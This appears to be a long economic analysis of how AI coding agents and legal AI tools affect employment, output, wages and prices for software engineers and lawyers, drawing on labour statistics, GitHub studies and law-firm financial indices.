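Crane and Soto study coders, a broader group than the developers Bessen studies. If the number of coders grew by 1% a year from about 5.7 million, the economy added fewer than 200,000 by early 2026. Bessen counts over 400,000 more developers. Both figures can be right only if other coding occupations lost about 200,000 jobs. That is plausible, because Crane and Soto also find the slowdown when they exclude developers, and the number of computer programmers, a separate occupation, has been shrinking for decades.

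The two studies also use different baselines. Bessen compares the number of developers with the number before ChatGPT, while Crane and Soto compare coder employment with an estimate of what it would otherwise have been.

But Crane and Soto's counterfactual leaves out the mechanism that Bessen considers most important, as their own example of bank tellers shows. Cash machines took over much of a teller's work, so each branch needed fewer tellers. But they also made branches cheaper to run, which, along with changes in regulation, encouraged banks to open more. Teller employment stayed roughly flat for decades after 1980. Crane and Soto's method shows a large shortfall of tellers because it compares teller employment with the growth of the banking industry, which was partly due to cash machines.

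Similarly, if AI makes software cheaper and software companies expand as a result, the expected number of coders rises too. The method measures each company's shortfall against that number but does not attribute any of the company's growth to AI. So a shortfall of 3 points a year is compatible with AI having increased, reduced or not changed the total number of coding jobs.

But the software industry has not been growing as bank branches did. The largest employer of developers is computer systems design, which mostly builds and runs software for other companies. The industry had 2,395,700 jobs of all kinds in July 2025 and 2,366,400 a year later, about 1% fewer, according to BLS's *All Employees, Computer Systems Design and Related Services*. Software publishers, which grew by almost 9% a year before the pandemic, have had almost no job growth since ChatGPT's release.

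Most of the growth in coding jobs has come from industries with few coders, such as insurance or retail, where coder employment has grown by about 2% a year since ChatGPT's release. In coder-intensive industries it has been flat. The Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that only 29% of developers work in computer systems design and 10% for software publishers. The profession can therefore keep growing even while a slump at technology companies dominates the news.

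### Job postings

Job postings for developers have changed more sharply than headcounts. American developer postings fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, then stayed roughly flat. Since late February 2025 they have risen by almost 15%, while postings for all jobs have fallen by 7%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. In mid-2026 developer postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

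Indeed Hiring Lab measures the rebound in software job postings starting from the launch of Claude Code, and calls the timing "a coincidence that cannot be ignored". The timing is weak evidence that coding agents created demand, because the rebound began from a very low point and any other cause of recovery in early 2025 would produce the same chart. The pattern extends beyond software. The occupations most exposed to AI generally lost the most postings between May 2022 and May 2026, but generally gained the most in the last of those four years.

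Developers' share of all postings has also been rising in most of the large economies that Indeed Hiring Lab tracks. Germany and France are the exceptions, and the increases are most consistent in English-speaking countries. The share can rise even when developer vacancies fall, for example if developer postings drop by 5% while total postings drop by 10%.

In the United States, the new demand is mostly for experienced developers. Senior roles account for 71% of the increase in developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title account for 37%, with some overlap. Over 47% of developer postings in April 2026 mentioned AI (Burleigh, 2026). Meanwhile, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

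Postings are a poor guide to the number of jobs because they reflect hiring, and much hiring only replaces people who leave. A firm with 100 developers that loses 15 a year might advertise for 15 replacements. If only seven leave because the job market is weak, the firm can roughly halve its adverts and keep all 100 jobs. Something like this must have happened across the country in 2022 and 2023, when postings collapsed but the number of coders did not. Similarly, the rebound in postings may partly reflect developers changing jobs again. Firms can also advertise a job they never fill, or use one advert to hire ten people.

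### Is demand for software elastic?

Narayanan and Kapoor make the boldest version of the case for elastic demand. They argue that people will buy much more software as it gets cheaper, and that producing it will take more engineers because AI does not replace them. This is often called the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal, because they made steam power cheap enough for many new uses. In the software version, developers' time corresponds to coal.

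Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the United States had almost no programmers in 1950 and now has millions. They contrast this with farming, where machines eliminated most jobs because people can eat only so much. Demand for software seems to have no comparable limit. A modern car runs on something like 100 million lines of code, and people now use AI to make small, single-use programs that nobody would have paid a developer to write.

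Demand for software has grown enormously, but that history doesn't show when the growth will stop. In 1900, someone could have made the same argument about cloth by pointing to a century of rising consumption. The small one-off programs are also weak evidence of more jobs, because a lawyer who gets a chatbot to write a tool for sorting files adds to the world's software without giving any developer more work. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the inventors of older programming languages such as COBOL also hoped to let everyone write software, but professionals ended up writing it anyway. It is reasonable to bet on the same outcome with AI, although none of those languages let people produce a program by describing it in plain English.

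Bessen's data don't measure the elasticity directly either. Productivity in the data is output per developer, so output by definition grows faster than productivity whenever the number of developers rises. The data would look the same whether customers bought more software because prices fell or for some other reason.

By a rough calculation, output grew about 2.2 times as fast as output per developer, if the 9.3% growth in output covers 2003 to 2025. If prices fell in step with productivity and nothing else contributed to growth, the elasticity would be about 2.2. But customers were also getting richer, and smartphones gave them new reasons to buy software. If half of the growth in output would have happened at constant prices, the elasticity is only about 1.1. If 60% would have, it is below 0.9, and higher productivity on its own would have reduced the number of developers.

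The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects 10% more developers by 2035. It attributes this growth to new products that need software, such as AI systems and electric vehicles, and to greater spending on security. It doesn't mention cheaper code. For developers and testers together, BLS also projects 10% growth, down from the ten-year growth of 15% it projected a year earlier.

The most direct test so far is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which followed 718 firms through records of their coding, task tracking and meetings. It compared changes at firms that had adopted AI coding tools with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them. The tools made coding more productive, but only part of the gain carried through to software output or employment. With coding agents, the extra code piled up waiting for colleagues to review it.

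This weakens the case for rapid displacement, and also the claim that AI has already caused a boom in demand. If firms release only a little more software, there is little reason to expect its price to fall, and customers have had little chance to respond to lower prices. In any case, the study can't be used to estimate the price elasticity of demand for the whole market. A firm that cuts its prices can win customers from its rivals, so its sales may rise sharply even when total demand barely changes.

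### What saturation would look like

Total spending on software would be a better guide than headcounts to whether demand is still elastic. At an elasticity of 2.2, a 10% price cut raises spending by about 13%, because customers buy so much more. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same cut lowers spending by about 5%. If software kept getting cheaper and total spending began to fall outside a recession, that would suggest demand was becoming saturated, as it did for cloth. Output could keep growing for years after that, but more slowly than output per developer, so the number of developers would shrink.

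If AI automated software development completely, output would keep growing quickly, and spending might too, but the money would go to AI providers and the owners of software firms while the number of developers fell. New uses for software could bring jobs back after saturation, but not after complete automation.

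## Coding agents and the parts of a software engineer's job they leave

Coding agents now write most of the code at some companies, but those companies still employ engineers. A common explanation is task bundling, meaning that an engineer's job combines writing code with other tasks. If people still have to decide what to build and check the result, automating the writing alone saves less than it appears to. Software is a good place to test this explanation because developers' tools record nearly every step between a line of code and a finished product.

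### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. A developer changes lines in one or more files and saves related changes together as a "commit". When a piece of work is ready, the developer opens a "pull request", asking colleagues to review the changes and then merge them into the project. From time to time the team packages the project as a numbered release that other people can install.

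The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which became popular in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, write and edit code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex when it runs remotely, work on an assignment alone and return a pull request. The table gives the change in weekly activity 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted each kind of tool.

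| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

The last column counts only the agents' own work, as a percentage of what the developer produced before. Autonomous agents cannot publish a release, so the column has no figure for that stage.

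With interactive agents, developers changed 8.4 times as many lines of code but published only 1.2 times as many releases. The study's headline figure of 30% more releases adds the effect of autocomplete on developers who adopted it in 2022 to the effect of interactive agents on developers who adopted them in 2025, so no single group achieved the full 30%. Adding the effects on lines of code in the same way, with autonomous agents included, gives a seventeenfold increase.

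### How far to trust the estimates

Developers often adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a similarly active developer who never adopted the tool and who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because by 2025 many developers were using AI without leaving public traces, so a comparison with that year's apparent non-users would have understated the effect.

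They also ran the method on two tools that don't use AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose by 23% with Docker, a program that packages software with everything it needs to run. Even if busy spells caused all of that 23%, the 109% increase for interactive agents would still be large.

The estimate for releases is less solid. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adopting an agent, about 14,000 of the roughly 121,000 adopters. The figures for lines and releases therefore describe partly different people. The estimate also varies by product, from a 29% increase among Claude Code users to close to zero for Codex and GitHub's interactive agent. Claude Code may be the better tool, or it may attract more skilled developers.

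Releases also vary in how much work they contain. Pull requests rose much more than releases did, so each release may now include more changes, in which case the 20% figure understates the gain in output. The study covers only public projects, which leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves, and its records end in March 2026.

Chen and Stratton found a similar gap in company software. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the number of finished work items didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also used machine learning to predict how long each item would take an engineer and found no sign that the items had become bigger, so bigger items don't explain the gap, at least in these firms.

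### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose an engineer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 30 on meetings, design, testing and review. If an agent makes coding eight times as fast, the coding takes 1.25 hours and the week's work takes 31.25 hours, so output per hour rises by 28%.

In general, if a share s of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest doesn't change, output rises by the factor

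1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even if writing the code took no time, output could rise only by a factor of 1/(1 − s), or by a third in this example.

Solving the formula for s gives the share of the work that coding would have to make up to produce a given increase in releases. An 8.4-fold speed-up and 20% more releases imply a share of about 19%. The combined figures for all tools, 17 times as many lines of code and 30% more releases, imply about 24%. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* pairs the eightfold increase with the 30% increase in releases, which mixes the two sets of figures and gives 26%.

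All three shares are plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor quote a 2019 paper reporting that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. But that range is too wide to be much of a test, because an eightfold speed-up in coding could then raise output by anywhere from 9% to 114%.

The calculation also treats growth in lines of code as a measure of speed. It is a poor measure, because agents tend to write longer code than people do for the same purpose, and developers throw some of it away. The 741% is also an average of individual percentage changes, which gives a lot of weight to people who had been doing little. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%. In the study, interactive agents raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and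 62% for the most active.

If agents only double the speed of coding, a 20% rise in releases implies that coding takes up about a third of the work, and faster coding could still bring substantial gains. If they speed up coding eightfold or more, most of the possible gain has already happened. The inflated line counts may therefore exaggerate how much the rest of the job limits output.

A bottleneck limits job losses as well as gains in output. If coding is a quarter of the work and customers buy no more software than before, a firm with instant coding could do without a quarter of its engineers but would still need the rest. Task bundling therefore limits how many jobs faster coding can eliminate, but doesn't by itself prevent losses. Demand for software determines how close firms come to that limit.

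### When faster coding adds work elsewhere

The formula assumes that the rest of the job takes as long as before. But *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* reports that, in Chen and Stratton's data, review times rose by 49% after firms adopted agents. If the engineer in the example spends three extra hours a week checking code, the gain in output falls from 28% to 17%.

The delay could be due to more code or to worse code. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) favours the second explanation, because reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request although pull requests were no bigger. Some firms also tightened their approval rules after outages, which may explain part of the increase. A firm can handle extra code by adding reviewers, but fixing faulty drafts requires better agents or clearer instructions.

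Sometimes one person's availability limits how fast a project moves. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton about a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes, and that colleague had time to look at the junior's work about once a week. A faster coding agent would not help much on that project.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor describe software engineering as a sandwich with three layers. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and deliver the result by testing, integrating and maintaining it. AI has compressed the middle layer. They argue that the outer layers remain because someone has to choose among the needs of users, the market and the organisation, and someone has to answer for what the team ships. Both kinds of work require a deep understanding of the code and the business, which engineers need time to build even when they write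 none of the code.

They compiled this list from engineers' own accounts of what resists automation. Fred Brooks made a similar argument forty years ago in *No Silver Bullet*. He argued that much of the difficulty of software lies in specifying exactly what it should do, and that better tools remove only the difficulties caused by clumsy technology.

The layers are a useful description, but the GitHub data test only part of it. The data begin when a developer changes a line of code, so they don't show how long the team spent deciding to change it. The direct evidence for a bottleneck is about review, which is part of delivery. The claim that deciding is just as hard to speed up is based mainly on engineers' accounts.

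It is also unclear whether the outer layers are staying the same size or growing. The essay says that AI has left them largely unchanged. Fortune (2026) described a slide that Narayanan showed at a machine-learning conference in July, in which the outer layers grow as the middle shrinks. Growth could mean engineers take on more ambitious projects, which would be good for employment, or that they spend their days checking faulty code, which would mostly be a drawback.

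### How much of the agents' code survives

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public projects, with records of who wrote each line. About 59% of the agents' code ended up in a commit. Developers chose not to keep most of the rest. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%.

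Narayanan and Kapoor cite an earlier version of this dataset, in which only 44% of the code survived. The increase to 59% may reflect better agents, a different mix of users, or both. A survival rate of 59% doesn't show that agents are wasteful, because people also delete many of their own drafts and there is no comparable figure for them. A language model rated 87.5% of the sessions as at least moderately successful.

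People asked agents to explain existing code in 18% of prompts and to write new code in 12%. This fits the argument that understanding a system takes up much of an engineer's time. It also means agents are helping with that understanding, so this part of the job may get faster too.

The security results are a stronger reason to keep people involved. When agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code, it introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. The earlier version of the dataset had put the difference at nine times. An automated scanner counted the vulnerabilities, and the developers had all chosen to have their sessions logged, so both figures may not hold for a company with strict security checks.

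The share of sessions in which agents wrote almost all the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% about eight months later. Baumann and colleagues call this "vibe coding", even if the engineer checks every line. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term only for people who don't supervise the agent or review its code, so the increase doesn't necessarily contradict their claim that most engineers keep control of their agents. In over a third of the dataset's vibe-coding sessions, the user kept a steady goal and corrected the agent's work in detail.

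### What economic models predict for wages and jobs

Economists were studying bundled tasks long before coding agents existed. Michael Kremer published the best-known model in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, so doing one task badly lowers the value of all the others.

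Suppose a program requires five steps, including coding and review, and each goes right 90% of the time. All five go right 59% of the time. If AI makes the coding flawless, that rises to 66%. Making the review flawless too would then add 7.3 percentage points, compared with 6.6 before the coding improved. Better coding therefore makes good reviewing more valuable, so reviewers could earn more.

Conversely, if cheap AI code is correct only 70% of the time, a flawless reviewer adds just 5.1 points in the model, and people who do the other steps become less valuable. This part of the model fits software less well, because reviewers are there to catch faulty code and can be needed more when there are more faults.

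Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply the same logic to automation in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). When machines take over some tasks, workers can spend the time they save on doing the remaining ones better, which can raise their pay. This only happens if people keep at least one task that matters to the result. If machines do every task well enough, employers have no reason to pay for labour. So pay can rise through most of the automation and then fall sharply at the end.

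*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026), by Luis Garicano and co-authors, focuses on whether an employer can split up a job. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks costs too much, so the person keeps the whole job and uses AI as a tool. In a weak bundle, the employer can give one task to AI and leave the person with a narrower job. Each person then handles more work, and employment falls unless demand grows enough to make up for it. Software engineering is a strong bundle if the reviewer has to understand the code almost as well as the person who wrote it. The bundle is weaker for a team that can write a complete specification and test the result automatically.

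David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that automation's effect on an occupation depends on whether it removes the tasks that require the most skill. If AI takes the easier tasks, the remaining job demands more expertise and fewer people qualify for it, so wages rise and employment tends to fall. If AI takes the expert tasks, more people can do what remains, so wages fall and employment can grow. For software engineers, the outcome depends on what kept other people from entering the profession. If the barrier was the ability to write code, agents should bring in many newcomers and lower pay. If it was judgement about what to build and whether it works, pay should rise for a smaller group of experienced engineers.

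These models conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. In the O-ring models, wages depend mainly on whether people keep an essential task. Autor and Thompson add that pay can fall even when people keep such a task, because many others may be able to do it. None of the models guarantees that the number of engineers won't fall, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast also requires demand for software to be elastic.

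### Can agents take over the remaining tasks?

Specification, testing and review are tasks too, and the bottleneck formula would also apply to them. If agents can speed up only a quarter of an engineer's work, output can rise by at most a third. At 90%, it can rise as much as tenfold, and a firm could do without nine in ten of its engineers if demand did not grow. How much bundling protects engineers' jobs therefore depends on the share of their work that AI cannot speed up, and this share has been shrinking.

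The study by Demirer and colleagues contains some of the best evidence for this objection. They built a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They fitted it to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. If a stage receives A times as much input and people's effort stays the same, its output rises by the factor

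(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponents reflect an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily extra code can replace human effort at the next stage. At 0, a stage would need the two in fixed proportions, while above 1, enough code could make up for almost any shortage of reviewers. With these values, even unlimited code raises the next stage's output by only 59%.

Applying the formula at one stage after another gives the gains that interactive agents would produce if they, too, helped only with writing code.

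| Stage | Predicted if agents only speed up writing | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | +58% | +187% |
| Commits | +32% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +20% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +9% | +20% |

The measured gains are at least twice as large as predicted at nearly every stage, which suggests that agents also help with organising and preparing changes. The model is highly simplified and holds human effort fixed, although developers can move the time they save to other stages, which could account for some of the difference. Still, Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving closer to the finished product as AI improves, and that the gap between code and releases may narrow.

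Some companies already use agents for specification and review as well as coding. McKinsey's *Beyond the copilot* describes three teams at Sonar, a maker of code-checking tools, that used agents to analyse customer feedback, define work items, write code and test it. The teams completed 2.2 times as many pull requests. AAIF, an industry group, reports that the company A Place for Mom runs its pull requests through a ten-stage review by several agents, and merged 2,822 of 3,478 over ten months. Businesses chose to publicise these successes, which had no comparison groups, and a high merge rate is weak evidence that the code was good. Still, the examples make it hard to argue that AI cannot do specification or review.

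Evidence from open-source projects is less favourable to the agents. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that those in which people reviewed other people's code led to related changes more often than those involving agents. Agents may give less useful advice, or developers may take it less seriously. A study summarised in *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) found that agents often tidied code locally, for instance by renaming variables, but changed a program's overall structure less often than human developers did.

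### The reply, and what would settle the dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will delegate more and more decisions to AI, but argue that a decision any company can delegate no longer gives a company an advantage over its rivals, so people move on to harder ones. Because software keeps getting more complex, they don't expect the harder decisions to run out. They add that accountability is a social choice, so laws and norms could still require a person to answer for the result even if agents became reliable enough to work unsupervised. They compare the engineer's eventual role to that of a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

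The reply gives good reasons to expect that some people will stay in charge, but not that there will be as many of them. A company may need only five people, rather than fifty, to make its most important product decisions. The crane example has the same problem, since one operator can lift what would otherwise take a large crew. Companies may want a named person to be responsible for each product, but that person could be responsible for the work of a hundred agents. Narayanan and Kapoor can get from accountability to stable employment only if careful supervision remains slow or demand for software grows as fast as each engineer's output.

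The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* proposes watching whether AI can pursue a goal when circumstances change, rather than just complete a fixed list of steps. When the article appeared in spring 2026, the best agents succeeded only about a quarter of the time on professional tasks that required switching between applications. That figure is already old, but pursuing a goal through changing circumstances is still a sensible test for the part of an engineer's job that involves deciding what to do, because the instructions are often flawed.

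In June 2026, a US export-control order created a test of whether better models relieve the bottleneck. It cut off access to Claude Fable 5, then one of the strongest coding models, and for about two and a half weeks its users mostly had to work with an older one. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), Yining Hua of Harvard found that these developers' rate of getting work merged barely changed. Five model upgrades during 2026 brought no reliable increase either, although first adopting an agent had brought a large one.

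This result is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect if human review sets the pace. But the older model was also capable, and two and a half weeks is too short for a team to reorganise. The result also doesn't rule out a sudden change once agents become good enough for teams to stop checking their work.

Employment data from individual firms cannot yet show whether coding agents have reduced the number of engineers. Chen and Stratton rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in the total workforce of firms that adopted agents, but for engineers alone they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. If agents raised output per engineer by 12%, a firm that kept its output constant would need about 11% fewer engineers, a fall too small for the study to rule out.

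The most informative figures would be the hours people spend specifying and checking each finished piece of software, and the number of faults that reach customers. If those hours fell steeply while faults stayed level, agents would be taking over that work. If faults rose instead, companies would only be skimping on it, and many would probably have to bring the reviewers back.

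## Lawyers: employment, legal demand and what AI does in law firms

American law firms and other legal-services businesses employed 1,251,200 people in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October* reported that this was a record. Employment in the sector had grown by 1.9% in a year, while total American employment had grown by 0.6%. Since Goldman Sachs published its 2023 estimate that AI could automate much of legal work, law firms have hired more people, raised their prices and earned record profits.

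### Lawyers and support staff

The figure for May 2026, 1,237,200, was also a record. The series covers everyone on the payroll of private businesses that mainly provide legal services, including receptionists. It leaves out judges, government lawyers and lawyers who work for companies in other industries. The Law Reporters' *US Legal Sector Employment Hits Record High in May* (2026) described the figure as covering lawyers, paralegals, legal assistants and, incorrectly, judges.

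Growth rates calculated from old press reports can also mislead, because the job figures in them may since have been revised. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Legal Services* (2026) gave 1,205,800 jobs for October 2025, which the Bureau later revised to 1,228,400. The revision added about as many jobs as the industry gained over the next twelve months. Comparing the original figure with the latest one gives growth of 3.8%, twice the rate calculated from the revised figure.

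The total doesn't show how lawyers and support staff fared separately. If lawyers made up 60% of employees and their number grew by 4% while the number of other employees fell by 1%, the total would grow by 2%, close to what happened. Levanon's occupational data show that employment of lawyers grew faster than average between 2023 and 2025, while the Bureau expects the number of paralegals to barely grow over ten years.

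In England and Wales, solicitors and legal support staff seem to be faring differently. The number of practising solicitors, the lawyers who advise clients and prepare most cases, reached a record 176,440 in April 2026, up 3.1% in a year, according to The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026). Paralegal adverts on the job site Adzuna fell by 61% between August 2023 and mid-2026. In the last year of that period, they fell by about 21% and adverts for legal secretaries fell by 37%, while all British vacancies fell by 7.1%.

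GenieAI, the legal-technology company that analysed the adverts, attributes the decline to AI and has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The comparison with all vacancies covers only one year, so it is unclear how much of the 61% decline reflects a weak job market. The percentages also imply that paralegal adverts had already halved by mid-2025, when legal AI was less capable and fewer firms used it, which casts doubt on AI as the cause. As with software, adverts can fall sharply while most existing staff keep their jobs.

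### Hours, prices and profits

The Thomson Reuters Institute, part of a company that sells legal databases and software, publishes a quarterly index of law firms' finances. These figures come from its *Q3 2025 Law Firm Financial Index* (2025) and *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026).

| Change from a year earlier | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked for clients | +3.9% | +2.7% |
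| Hours per lawyer | +0.4% | −0.4% |
| Hourly rates agreed with clients | +7.4% | +7.0% |
| Direct expenses, mainly lawyers' pay | +8.5% | +8.1% |
| Overheads, including technology | +7.5% | +8.3% |

The industry calls the first row "demand" and the second "productivity". The second label is confusing because a lawyer who uses AI to finish a contract in half the time becomes less productive by this measure. Together, the rows imply that the number of lawyers at these firms grew by 3% to 3.5% a year. Hours per lawyer barely changed, so the firms weren't keeping idle staff.

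Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) found legal demand on course for its strongest year since 2021, instead of the steep declines, and possible contraction by mid-year, that the company's January forecasts had pointed to. Associates, the salaried lawyers below partner level, worked more hours than a year earlier, while partners who share in the firm's profits worked fewer. The opposite pattern would be more likely if AI were mainly replacing junior lawyers' work.

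Wells Fargo, whose sample includes 69 of the 100 highest-earning American firms, found even faster growth. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that hours rose by 4.8% and revenue by 12.4% in that period. Revenue per hour therefore rose by about 7%, and higher prices account for roughly three-fifths of the revenue growth. Clients also took longer to pay. Profits had risen by 13% in 2025, according to *Thomson Reuters’ State of the US Legal Market report* (2026). Reuters' *U.S. law firm profits leapt in 2025, but ‘warning signs’ loom* attributes much of the surge at the end of that year to higher billing rates.

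These price rises make law a poor fit for Bessen's explanation of software jobs, which relies on falling prices. Legal work could still have become cheaper if each hour now produced more. If AI let lawyers do 20% more in an hour, a 7% higher rate would mean an 11% lower price for each piece of work. But clients haven't noticed such savings. In a 2025 survey of corporate legal departments, 59% had seen no clear savings from their outside lawyers' use of AI, according to Brown (2026), in *Hiring for Legal Jobs Is Setting Records. Will the Surge Continue?*

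Law firms are spending on both AI and people. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Bet on Both AI and Humans, for Now* (2026) reports that Kirkland & Ellis is putting $500 million into AI while opening new offices. It also cites a survey in which 87 firms had invested in new technology and 61 were adding office space. *SME firms focus on profit over turnover amid AI spending* (Rose, 2026) reports that four in five small and medium-sized British firms have set money aside for AI.

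Lawyers may not rely on the AI their firms buy, and a consultant told Bloomberg Law that many partners are still reluctant to. Lawyers outside the large firms may have little access to AI. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that 59% of the American public defenders interviewed had never used AI professionally. One had access only to the free legal database that came with bar membership, and court orders protecting evidence stopped some from using AI even to transcribe recordings.

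### What AI does in each part of the job

A lawyer's work has at least seven parts, and AI helps with some far more than others.

| Part of the work | What AI can do | What remains for the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Find and summarise cases and statutes | Check that the sources exist and support the argument |
| Document review | Sort files by relevance and confidentiality | Set the criteria and decide doubtful cases |
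| Drafting | Write first versions of contracts, letters and motions | Understand what each provision means for the client |
| Advice | Explain the law and list the options | Weigh them against the client's aims and finances |
| Negotiation | Suggest wording and predict objections | Judge the other side and make concessions |
| Court | Prepare outlines and questions | Appear before the judge and respond to events |
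| Winning clients and running the practice | Answer enquiries, schedule and bill | Earn the client's trust |

The best controlled evidence covers the first few rows. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which law students did six legal tasks, such as analysing a complaint or writing a persuasive letter. The students used OpenAI's o1-preview model, Vincent AI (a legal tool that looks up real sources before it answers), or no AI. Productivity rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent.

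Both tools also improved the quality of the work, whereas an earlier trial with GPT-4 found large gains in speed but only slight and uneven gains in quality. Students who used o1-preview handed in more invented material, which courts can punish lawyers for, but those who used Vincent made about as many such errors as students without AI.

The models tested are now two years old, so current ones would probably do better. But the participants were students, and experienced lawyers may gain less on work they already do quickly. The tasks were also self-contained, with no opponent, no judge and no client changing the instructions halfway through. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) object in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that such task-based tests "overemphasize precisely the thing that language models are good at" and miss the sustained reasoning that important cases require.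 Their objection is a fair warning against assuming that a 140% gain on a letter, though real, means a 140% gain for a law firm.

The value of the gain depends on how much of their day lawyers spend on legal work, which at small firms is surprisingly little. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Clio, which sells practice-management software, of 40,000 of its customers. In an eight-hour day, the average lawyer did 2.3 hours of billable work, billed clients for 1.9 of those hours and was paid for 1.6. Finding clients, administration and chasing payments took up most of the rest of the day.

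Using AI to double the speed of billable work would save this lawyer about 70 minutes a day, while using it to halve the time spent on everything else would save nearly three hours, enough to more than double the time available for clients. So for small firms, an AI system that answers enquiries and collects payments could matter more than one that drafts contracts. The lawyer would still need to find more clients to fill the extra time.

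### When both sides have AI

Whether a client wins a dispute or settles it on good terms depends partly on how the client's legal work compares with the opponent's. Curl and colleagues argue that if AI helps both sides produce more, each must do more to keep its position. Lawyers' output then rises without the client getting a better or cheaper result.

A standard economic model of contests makes this precise. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the legal work done on the case. If the two sides do x and y units of work, each unit costs c, and the dispute is worth V, the first side's expected gain is

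V × x/(x + y) − c × x

When each side chooses the best amount of work given the other's choice, each does V/(4c) units and spends V/4, so spending does not depend on the cost per unit, c.

In a hypothetical dispute over $1 million, lawyers charge $500 an hour and do one unit of work an hour. Each side buys 500 hours for $250,000 and has an even chance of winning. If AI doubles what a lawyer does in an hour, each side buys 1,000 units, which still take 500 hours and cost $250,000, and the chances stay even. The price elasticity of demand in this example is exactly 1, so higher productivity leaves the number of lawyers unchanged. If only one side has AI, its chance of winning rises to two-thirds, so each side has a reason to adopt AI, though neither is better off once both have.

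Real disputes have limits that the model leaves out. Courts cap the length of filings, some cases have an obvious answer, and a judge can refuse to let the parties spend more than a case is worth. A lot of legal work also involves no opponent. A couple gains nothing from a longer will, so AI could cut the hours spent on estate planning without anyone adding them back.

Curl and colleagues' main historical evidence comes from discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Computers made documents much easier to search, which could have made discovery cheaper, but they also greatly increased the number of documents. Lawyers can demand huge numbers of files to run up the other side's costs, or bury the useful files they hand over among thousands of irrelevant ones. Among the 200 largest American companies, average litigation costs in big cases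 rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. An association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties exchange over 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The rise in costs may also reflect more lawsuits, larger claims or higher hourly rates, and defence lawyers have an interest in making discovery look wasteful. Curl and colleagues say that good data on discovery are scarce. The episode does show that a large improvement in search technology can coincide with rising legal bills.

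Contracts have also grown longer, with merger agreements going from 35 single-spaced pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. The legal scholar John Coates considers the extra length a useful response to new legal risks, which would mean clients got something for their money. Negotiators can also find terms that benefit both sides, so the contest model fits deals less well than lawsuits. But someone still has to understand the whole agreement. If AI drafts 50 more provisions in a minute, reading them and working out what they mean for the business takes much longer.

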